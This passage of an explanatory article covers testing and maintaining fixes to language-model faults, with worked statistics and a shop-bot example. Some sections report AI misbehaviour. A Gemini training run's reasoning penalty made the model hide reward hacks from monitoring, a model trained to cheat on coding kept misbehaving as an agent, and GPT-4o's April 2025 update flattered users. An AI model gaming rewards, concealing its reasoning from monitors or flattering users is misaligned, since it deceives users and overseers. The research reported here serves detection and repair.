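Bhalla and colleagues then tried four remedies during training. They removed examples or parts of them, steered the activations, or added a prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model could attribute the behaviour to the prompt instead of learning it as a general habit. The remaining method, reward shaping, subtracts a penalty:

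new reward = reward − λ × score for the unwanted behaviour

Suppose an answer that complies with a harmful request has a reward of 1.0 and a refusal has 0.6, and a detector scores them 0.9 and 0.1 for harmful compliance. With λ = 0.5, both rewards become 0.55, so the pair no longer trains the model to comply. With λ = 1, they become 0.1 and 0.5, so the pair trains it to refuse. Removing the pair would also stop it from training the model to comply, but would not train the model to refuse.

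This helps explain why reward shaping worked best for harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. The models also kept much of the gain in general ability from DPO. Adding a prompt gave no consistent improvement. Steering worked poorly when applied to the chosen answers and better when applied to the rejected ones. Reward shaping left the examples in place and changed how training scored them, although Goodfire describes training on a "debugged dataset".

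The other faults were harder to remove. The best remedies reduced physics flattery, fan fiction and invented links on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and some invented links remained. After Bhalla and colleagues removed fan-fiction examples that matched certain text patterns, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write fan fiction. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data from an earlier training stage. They suspect that other examples in the preference data strengthened a tendency the model already had.

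Repairs can also change more than their target. In one experiment, researchers tried to reduce a single formatting habit, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Most methods also reduced the other kinds of formatting, probably because the detectors responded to a general style. Penalties based on sparse autoencoder features were more precise but removed less of the habit.

The researchers also planted faults, including one that OpenAI had found in its own models, a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data and created new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the preference data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of standard tests. All four remedies greatly reduced this. The researchers had built the goblin detector from examples generated by GPT-4.1-mini, so the experiment shows that the remedies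 can remove a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

### Why the work needed open data

This investigation would have been possible with very few models. Ai2 said in September 2026 that Goodfire had used the individual preference pairs, versions of the model saved between training stages, the training recipes and a standard set of evaluations. Open-weight models usually come with only their final weights.

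Without the preference pairs, the researchers could still have shown that the model complied with harmful requests, but they would have had no examples to inspect or remove. They used the version saved just before DPO to show that the fault appeared during DPO, and as a starting point for retraining. With the recipe, they could repeat the training and change only the data or the reward, so that a difference in the result had one likely cause. They needed the evaluations to check whether a safer model had become worse at other things. The fan-fiction case also required the data from the earlier stage, because the preference pairs alone didn't explain the habit.

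Llama's developer hasn't released its training data, but Bhalla and colleagues could still study Llama because they trained the base model on Ai2's data themselves. They could not have used this method to find which examples caused a fault in the finished Llama chat model. If the shop's bot runs on a closed model, only the provider can investigate the original training.

The shop has full access to any examples it writes itself, so the employee can count how many of her thirty replies promise a refund before she trains a model on them.

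## Testing whether a fix works and what else it changes

Suppose the employee takes the refund promises out of her thirty replies and the shop retrains the bot on them. The bot now answers the complaint that started the work warmly. To find out whether she has a lasting fix, she has to compare the old and new bots on five kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What a bad result would mean |
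|---|---|---|
| Original case | "Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday." | The fix doesn't work at all |
| Rewording | "It's Thursday and Monday's delivery still isn't here." | The fix depends on certain words |
| New case of the same fault | "The shoes came two days after the wedding." | The fix covers too little |
| Near miss, where the old behaviour was right | "My parcel came a day early, thank you!" | The fix covers too much |
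| Unrelated task | "Do these boots run large?" | The fix has side effects elsewhere |

She should report each kind of prompt separately, because an overall score depends on how many of each kind the test contains. If 100 of 1,000 prompts are near misses and the new bot fails 30 that the old bot passed, the overall score falls by only three percentage points.

These prompts suit every kind of fix, but each kind is likely to fail in different places. A decoding rule should be tested with many near misses, a weight edit with questions that require full answers, and steering with unrelated questions in several languages. After a change to the system prompt, some of the unrelated prompts should test the rules it already contained.

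### Why the fix needs fresh cases

The thirty complaints she trained on can't measure the fix, because training made exactly those replies more probable. The same problem affects any prompt that helped her choose between versions. Suppose she writes 20 versions of an instruction, tries each on the same 50 prompts and keeps the best, and suppose every version really fails 10% of the time. A single version has a 3.4% chance of failing at most once in 50 replies. If luck affects each version independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is

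1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

So she could easily report a failure rate of 2% for an instruction that fails one time in ten.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how a measured effect can shrink on new questions. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on subtly harmful medical advice and looked for changes in its answers on other subjects. In a trial run with seven sets of questions, two sets showed the clearest changes. One tested whether the model declines resources and powers its task doesn't require, and the share of good answers fell by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for both sets, and the fall on the resources set was 12 points. The first estimate came from few questions and had a wide margin of error, and some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a measure because it showed a large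 effect.

The employee therefore needs fresh prompts every time tuning produces a version she might release. She can collect them in advance, work freely with most of them, and set several batches aside unread. She tests each candidate for release on a new batch, and if it fails, she can read the failures and use them to improve the fix. If she reused one batch for ten useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. She should also keep all rewordings of a complaint in the same batch, since a reworded training example isn't really a fresh case.

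### Counting repairs and new failures

Suppose a fresh batch contains 1,000 prompts. The old bot gave 80 bad replies and the new one gives 20, so the failure rate has fallen from 8% to 2%. But 15 of the 20 failures are on prompts that the old bot answered well:

| | New bot right | New bot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old bot right | 905 | 15 |
| Old bot wrong | 75 | 5 |

The fix repaired 75 replies and broke 15. Most shops would prefer a fix that repaired 60 and broke none, although the totals would be the same. The employee can also read the 15 broken replies to look for a pattern. If 12 of them are apologies to customers whose parcels came early, she knows what to add to the training examples. But if a broken reply does more than five times as much harm as a repaired one prevents (75/15 = 5), the shop is worse off with the new bot.

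McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain the difference between the two counts. It ignores the 910 prompts on which both bots did equally well or badly. If the fix made no difference overall, each of the other 90 would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, so there should be about 45 of each. The test statistic grows with the distance from this even split:

(75 − 15)² / (75 + 15) = 3,600 / 90 = 40

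Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one above 40 less than once in a billion tests. This probability is called the p-value. When fewer than about 25 prompts change, it is safer to calculate the p-value directly, as the chance that tossing a fair coin once per changed prompt would give a split at least as uneven.

Pairing the prompts helps most when the improvement is small. Suppose a fix reduces failures from 40 to 25 out of 1,000 prompts, repairing 18 and causing three new ones. The coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Someone who treated the totals as results from two separate sets of 1,000 prompts would get about 0.06 and might dismiss a real improvement.

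A rough formula gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a net change:

n ≈ 7.8 × (share of prompts that change) / (net change)²

For the shop's fix, this is 7.8 × 0.09 / 0.06² ≈ 195 prompts. That is enough to establish the benefit, but only about three of those prompts would produce the new failures, too few to reveal that the bot apologises for early parcels.

Comparing several fixes at once makes a lucky result more likely. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, presents free software that runs paired tests and corrects for the number of comparisons. One option, Holm's method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. With ten comparisons, a smallest p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.20. Chandrahas applied the method to published scores of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible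 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including one of 1.3 percentage points. (Only total scores were public, so the analysis couldn't pair the answers, and a paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps.)

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the employee adds the correct refund period to the bot's prompt, asks 300 different refund questions and never sees "30" again. If the bot still had probability p of failing on each question, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that chance is 0.049, so a failure rate of about 1% is still barely plausible.

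As in the earlier calculation for spotting a rare fault, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Even after 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about three wrong answers a day if customers ask 300 refund questions daily.

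The limit applies only to questions like the ones she asked. If she wrote all 300 questions herself in tidy English, they are weak evidence about questions from customers who type in a hurry or in Polish.

### Sampling each prompt more than once

The bot samples its words, so chance also affects the table of repairs and new failures. Suppose the bot fails half the time on 160 of the 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. Each run produces about 80 failures, but not on the same prompts. If she runs the unchanged bot twice, her table will list about 40 repairs and 40 new failures (160 × 0.5 × 0.5 for each). Some of the 15 replies that the fix seemed to break may therefore be due to chance.

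Running the old bot twice shows how much its answers vary when nothing has been changed. Kaplan calls this a null test and ran it on every version of the models in the study. On the questions about resources, two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about three percentage points.

She can also draw several replies to each prompt from both bots and compare failure rates. McNemar's test no longer fits, since a prompt can now fail three times in ten. Instead, she calculates the change in failure rate for each prompt and averages the changes. With n prompts and k replies per prompt from each bot, the variance of this average is

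(B + W/k) / n

B measures how much the fix's real effect differs between prompts, and W measures the randomness of single replies. More replies per prompt reduce only the randomness. Suppose B is 0.02 and W is 0.06:

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.89 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.51 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.28 points |

For the same number of replies, testing more prompts gives a more precise average than repeating each prompt. Repeats still help show which prompts the fix really broke, so a reasonable plan is to test many prompts once and then rerun those whose results changed.

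Ten replies to one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for margins of error that account for this, and Chandrahas notes that the corrected margins can be more than three times as wide as the ones people usually report. The usual solution is to repeatedly draw prompts at random from the results, keeping each prompt's replies together, and measure how much the average varies between draws. Kaplan treats rewordings the same way, counting the six versions of each question as one unit.

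The rule of three should also count prompts rather than replies. If the 300 clean replies come from 30 prompts with ten replies each, the bot could still fail regularly on up to one in ten similar prompts (3/30).

Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature to make test results steadier. If the employee lowered it for the test, they would get a precise measurement of a bot with different settings from the one customers use.

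### When a test finds no side effects

"No significant change" on unrelated tasks can mean that the fix is harmless or that the test was too small to detect the harm. Suppose the new bot answers 500 unrelated questions, getting 10 right that the old one got wrong and 12 wrong that the old one got right. The net loss is 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.1. Any loss is therefore probably below two points.

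For each result of "no change", Kaplan reports such a range and the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change in how often the models refused ranged from 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

An average across many kinds of task can hide damage to one of them. In Kaplan's trial run, the overall score on seven question sets didn't change, even though the scores on two of them clearly did.

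Retraining can also cause side effects unrelated to the corrections. Kaplan therefore compared the model trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct answers to the same medical questions. The model trained on correct answers refused 79% of harmful requests, compared with 87% before any fine-tuning, although the test was so small that this difference could be chance. The shop could likewise retrain a second copy of the bot on thirty ordinary replies. If both copies get worse at answering questions about sizes, the warm tone isn't the cause.

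### Fixes that hide a fault

If the shop retrains its bot with a penalty for refund replies that contain "30 days", the bot may learn to write "a month" instead. A test that searches for "30 days" would then find no failures, even though customers would still get the wrong information.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too during a training run. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, like the test that always passes in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning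 became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the 100 in its reasoning at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. Counting only the openly discussed hacks would show a 10% fall, even though hacking had increased. Counting hacking terms would show an even larger apparent improvement.

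To tell whether a fix removed a behaviour or only hid it, a team has to detect the behaviour without relying on what the model writes about it. For a coding task, it can run the finished program on hidden tests and inspect whether the program solves the problem or only passes the visible tests. It then counts all shortcuts and the share that the model mentions in its reasoning. If the fix removed the fault, the total falls. If the total stays the same or rises while mentions fall, the model has become harder to monitor. A comparison run helps identify the cause. In a similar run at Google without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

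The team shouldn't test a fix with the same detector that guided it. If training lowers the score from a detector of goblin mentions, the model may have stopped mentioning goblins, or it may have learned phrasings that the detector misses. A different detector, or a person reading a sample of the outputs, can show which happened.

A fault can also disappear in one setting and remain in another. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave more widely. After further safety training on chat prompts, the model looked fine in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

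Kaplan found a similar split between answers with and without reasoning. When three quarters of the training examples contained harmful advice, the model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it reasoned before it answered:

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Change on questions about resources, in points | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions | 2% | 42% |

The first row compares the model with the copy trained only on correct advice. The model's activations changed steadily as the share of harmful examples grew, even where the answers with reasoning stayed the same. The written reasoning was about as harmless as the answers, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. Kaplan studied planted faults in two small models, only one of which can reason, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, a team should test a fix in every setting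 it might use, because a fault that seems fixed with reasoning on could return when somebody shortens the reasoning to save money.

Hiding a fault is sometimes acceptable. If the shop's filter blocks every reply with the wrong refund period, customers don't see the error even though the model still generates "30". The shop should check replies before and after the filter so it knows what would happen if the filter failed.

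### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a company with many tests can miss a side effect that none of them measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A team that has tested fixes separately therefore still needs to test them together.

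Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

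The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. The new reward trained the model to win users' approval, and the trial also measured approval, so flattery could improve both the reward and the trial results. Testing a fix with the detector that guided it has much the same problem.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking future releases over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is the judgement of people who have used the model.

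## Packaging a fix and keeping it through model updates

Suppose the retrained bot does well on all five kinds of prompt. The shop now has to store the fix, put it into the live system and check after every update that it still works. What it stores depends on the remediation path:

| Path | Stored object | Who can deploy it | Cost per request | Rollback | What can stop it working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
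| Decoding | Constraint file, such as a glossary or schema | Whoever runs the model; schemas also work through some interfaces | From a small saving to about triple the running time | Delete the rule | A new vocabulary; a provider that drops the feature |
| Instructions | Prompt version | Anyone who uses the model | A few more tokens to process | Restore the old version | A conflicting rule; a model that reads the text differently |
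| Output filter | Version of the checking program | Anyone who handles replies before the customer does | One check, plus retries | Switch it off | New wordings of the fault |
| Activations | Steering vector, layer, strength and trigger | Whoever runs the weights | A small calculation per token | Set the strength to zero | A change to the weights |
| Weights | Edited weights | Whoever runs the weights | None | Reload the original weights | Further training, compression or a new model |
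| Weights, with edits kept separately | Edit memory | Whoever runs the weights | A search, plus a small calculation | Delete the entry | A search that misses; a new model |
| Training | Adapter | Whoever runs the weights, or a provider that hosts adapters | Up to about a quarter more time | Unload it | A new or updated base model |
| Training | New checkpoint (a full set of weights) | Whoever runs the weights | None | Return to the old checkpoint | A successor trained without the repaired data |

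An adapter is small because it stores only a simplified change to the weights. LoRA, the usual kind, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and computes

output = Wx + BAx

where A reduces the input x to r numbers and B expands them again. The number r is called the rank. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, and with r = 16, A and B together contain about 66,000. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, give 35 megabytes for a complete adapter of this rank on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

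An edit memory can use adapters too. *LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each edited fact, so later edits can't overwrite earlier ones, but storage grows with every edit. To save space, it reduces each adapter to the lowest rank at which it still passes tests on the edited question, rewordings and unrelated questions. About 80% of 2,000 edits passed at rank 1. The reduced adapters took up 5.2 times less memory than the full ones and still worked after 50,000 edits. However, the test supplied the right adapter for each question, so it doesn't show whether a live system would find that adapter among 50,000.

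### Fixes released as patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating language models with small patches between major versions, as software companies do with their products. In the paper's scenario, a vendor has sold a model that sometimes writes toxic text, and a safer model already exists. The vendor trains a patch that makes the old model behave more like the safer one, and customers add it to their copies.

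The patch is a list of 50 artificial tokens that the customer's program puts in front of every request. It works much like a system prompt, except that training sets the tokens' numerical values directly and they needn't correspond to any words. The vendor first trains the patch to reproduce the safer model's replies, then uses DPO to make those replies more probable relative to the old model's own. The old model's weights don't change.

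For Llama 2 7B, the patch has about 200,000 numbers, which would fit in less than half a megabyte. Arif and colleagues compared it with LoRA adapters:

| Method | Added numbers | Extra running time | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 16 | 40.0 million | 24.0% | 73.1% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 22.5% | 69.2% |
| Patch | 0.2 million | 2.5% | 69.2% |

The instruction "Generate safe responses" had only a marginal effect on toxicity. The adapters were probably slow because the model computed their output, BAx, separately. A developer can avoid that by adding BA to the model's weights, W, before deployment, but then one copy of the model can't serve customers who need different adapters.

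The patch is less portable than ordinary software. A customer who can send only text to a model can't install it, because the artificial tokens aren't text. It can be added only to models that use the same number of activations per token, and it was trained for only one set of weights. The experiments measured toxicity, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, but not what happens when customers install patches in their own products.

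### Several fixes at once

A vendor that releases patches will soon have more than one. Arif and colleagues tried three ways of combining a patch against toxicity with one against gender bias. Lower is better in both columns:

| Patches on Llama 2 7B | Toxic rate | Score for gendered language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
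| Second patch trained on top of the first, both used | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on each fault in turn | 58% | 0.03 |

Averaging destroyed both fixes. The last two methods mixed examples of toxicity into the training on bias, and still lost part of the first fix. The paper concludes that simply joining patches together combines their effects, but an 83% toxic rate is a poor result when the first patch alone achieves 43%. (The bias patch alone brought the toxic rate to zero, but the quality of the text collapsed, so this isn't a usable fix.)

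The order of the fixes can also matter. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of weight editing, compression and unlearning, which trains a model to forget chosen material. With an unlearning method called gradient difference, reversing the order changed the success of the edits by 0.40 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. With another method, RMU, the difference was at most 0.01. A team that adds a fix should therefore rerun the tests for all earlier fixes and record the order in which it applied them.

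### Weight edits after further training

If the shop edits a fact into its model and later fine-tunes the model for a warmer tone, the fine-tuning may erase the edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested this in 254 configurations. They edited between 100 and 10,000 facts into a model, fine-tuned it on unrelated material such as everyday reasoning questions, and asked it about the facts again. On one set of facts, full fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate by an average of 38%, and two methods that train only a small number of added weights reduced it by just under 30%.

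Individual results differ widely from the averages. Full fine-tuning reduced edit success by 4.5% on GPT-J and by 74% on Llama 2. On GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits intact but destroyed most of AlphaEdit's. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered their success rate from 93% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit is more fragile because it changes the model in directions that are barely involved in storing existing knowledge, so fine-tuning can overwrite those changes without increasing its loss.

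Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning made many edited facts disappear but hardly changed how many facts from the original training a model still gave correctly.

The two papers had different results when fine-tuning left the edited layers unchanged. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last few layers of GPT-2 XL, well above the edited one, and the edits lasted as well as the original facts. Cheng and colleagues also left the edited layers of Llama 2 unchanged, but after 1,000 edits, success fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 91% when they fine-tuned every layer. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each of them. The papers used different models and editing methods, so a team can't assume that freezing the edited layers will work. Fine-tuning first and then applying the edits from a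 saved list is safer.

A lost edit doesn't always bring back the old error. One edit changed a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A regression test that only searched for "Paris" would have passed. The shop's test should likewise check that the bot says 14 days, because a bot that no longer says 30 might say 21.

### Compression

Companies often compress a model before they deploy it, by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives a common formula for the distance between neighbouring values:

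step = largest weight / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with four bits and 0.00625 with eight. Suppose a fix changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.53. With four bits, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. With eight bits, they round to different values.

A small fix can still survive four-bit rounding on average. If it adds 0.01 to many weights spread evenly between rounding points 0.1 apart, about one in ten crosses a boundary and moves by a full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.01. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) explains why this averaging can fail, using models that had learned to forget certain texts but recalled them again after compression.

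They traced much of the problem to rounding during training. The training programs stored weights in a 16-bit format whose values lie further apart for larger numbers. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a training step of 0.00001 rounds back to the starting value every time. Only weights very close to zero could change. In the programs Yuan and Yuan measured on two widely used tests, 83 to 95% of weights stayed the same. Some four-bit formats then round nearly all weights close to zero to the same few values, which removes the change.

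Yuan and Yuan replaced ordinary rounding with random rounding, in which a small step sometimes moves a weight to the next value, so that steps add up correctly on average. Compression to one four-bit format raised a score for word-for-word recall by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with random rounding. They recommend measuring the share of weights that training has changed. This is a sensible check for any fix made by fine-tuning, although they tested only forgetting.

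Factual edits also suffer from compression, and the method of compression matters. The following scores come from Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who compressed Llama 3 8B to four bits before or after editing it. A score of 1 means that every edit worked:

| Editing method | AWQ compression, better / worse order | GPTQ compression, better / worse order |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.79 / 0.43 |
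| MEMIT | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| LoRA | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.58 / 0.21 |

Editing before compression generally worked better with GPTQ, and editing afterwards with AWQ. A general knowledge test would not have revealed these differences, since the models scored about 0.59 on it with either kind of compression. In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) edited financial facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive, into a small four-bit model. All five editing methods succeeded almost every time on the original question, but only 12 to 28% of the time on rewordings. They ran the experiment once and without an uncompressed model for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the failure compression caused. In any case, the shop should run its regression tests on the compressed model that customers will use.

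### A new base model

Model developers often replace their models. According to Chen and colleagues, Apple changed the language model on its devices at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and its documentation ties each adapter to one version of the model.

An adapter can't load if the new model has different layers, and it may work badly even if the layers match. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict which tags each of 19 people would give to films, then moved them to an updated model with the same structure. Average accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and 23% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The second figure is larger because the update also corrected some answers.

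In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model further to imitate updates and found that an old adapter may still be better than none. Retraining is more reliable, but at four hours per adapter, a company with 2,000 adapters would need 8,000 hours on a graphics processor for every update. ReLoRA starts from a mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model, and it reached the required quality up to 8.9 times as fast as the alternatives. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert an adapter for use with a different model without training data.

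Developers can also train an adapter for the new model on the old model's outputs. Chen and colleagues ran the old model with its adapter on saved film descriptions, recorded the probability it gave each tag, and trained a new adapter to match those probabilities. This kept accuracy at its previous level and took 38 minutes on a phone. The method suits phones because they may no longer have the user's original choices. The shop can more simply keep the employee's thirty replies and retrain on them. When Chen and colleagues did the equivalent, accuracy was more than two points higher than before the update on both Qwen models. Retraining on the replies also avoids passing on the old bot's mistakes.

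A prompt is text, so a new model can always load it, but its effect can change. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers took prompts tuned for one model and tested them on another, using chess puzzles. Performance improved in 31 of the 49 model pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that moving prompts between models caused an average loss of 1.4% on a task about whether one statement follows from another, apparently because each prompt dealt with the mistakes of the model it came from. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports gains that usually carried over to other models but were smaller there. Even when transfer is common, there can be exceptions. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), one shortened prompt failed on all five of the other models.

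These studies moved prompts between different models rather than between versions of one model, and the prompts were meant to improve general performance. A sentence stating the 14-day refund period is likely to transfer better. An instruction that offsets a model's tendency is riskier, because a new model may not have that tendency. If the new model's tone is already warm, telling it to apologise more could make it apologise excessively.

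A steering vector depends on one model's activations, so the shop should keep the warm and curt replies the employee used to calculate it. She can then run them through a new open-weight model, calculate a new vector, and choose the strength again.

### A service that ends

A fix can also stop working because a company withdraws the service that applies it. In September 2024, Goodfire released a chat interface for Llama 3 8B that let users strengthen or weaken sparse autoencoder features. The page that introduced it, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, now has a notice from February 2026: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Goodfire named no replacement in the notice, although it introduced Silico two months later.

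Llama 3's weights are still available, so whether a user could continue depends on what they saved. The interface steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's vector to the activations at layer 19. A user who had saved that vector, the layer and a suitable strength could steer the model in the same way with their own software. To clamp the feature to a fixed value, they would also need the part of the autoencoder that measures its current value. A user who had saved only the label "warm tone" and a slider position would have nothing to load. Goodfire also found that suppressing a behaviour often required turning down several similar features, so a user would have to save all of them.

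Fixes made through prompts or training also depend on services. The restrictions on supplying the start of an answer and the closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, both described earlier, can end these fixes in the same way.

### What to write down

When a fix is lost, a good record lets someone else rebuild it or decide that the new model doesn't need it. The shop's record for late parcels might look like this:

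| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failing input | "Where is my parcel? It was due on Monday.", with the full prompt and settings; 14 of 20 replies were curt |
| Model version | Base model, adapter, prompt and compression in use that day |
| Diagnosis | Curt replies to complaints under every prompt tried; cause in the weights not located |
| Fix | Adapter 3, with the thirty replies and the training settings |
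| Regression test | 200 complaints and 100 near misses, with the pass mark for each |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Remove when | A new base model passes the test without the adapter |

The diagnosis should separate what the team tested from what it suspects, since a later reader may otherwise spend a week on a guess. The team should also record the exact model version, because the same failure can have a different cause in the next model. The owner decides whether a failed test should delay an update, and someone has to take over that role when the owner leaves.

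The removal condition keeps the shop from maintaining fixes it no longer needs. After an update, the owner first tests the new model without the fix. If the model passes, the owner can remove the fix. Otherwise, they test the old fix on the new model and retrain or recalculate it if necessary. If they tested only with the fix in place, they could keep it for years, because a pass wouldn't show whether the model still needed it.

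Published work from IBM shows that the test can be useful on its own. Shbita and colleagues wanted models to turn descriptions into sequence diagrams, but had no standard way to score the diagrams. They listed the kinds of error, such as bad syntax and missing steps, and built a test from examples. Adding worked examples to the prompt then raised one model's score from 47 to 74 and another's from 65 to 81. They could use the same test on both models, and it will still work on later versions.

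Their debugging procedure has four phases: detecting an issue, gathering evidence, analysing behaviour and refining the model. None of these includes assigning an owner or setting a condition for removing the fix. OpenAI's account of the goblins contains most of the other fields, including the affected models, the evidence for the cause and the changes to training, but not when the instruction in Codex should be removed. There is little public evidence about everyday practice. Companies describe individual incidents, and some say they add tests afterwards, but none appears to have published a complete log of its fixes or a count of how many still worked after the next model update.
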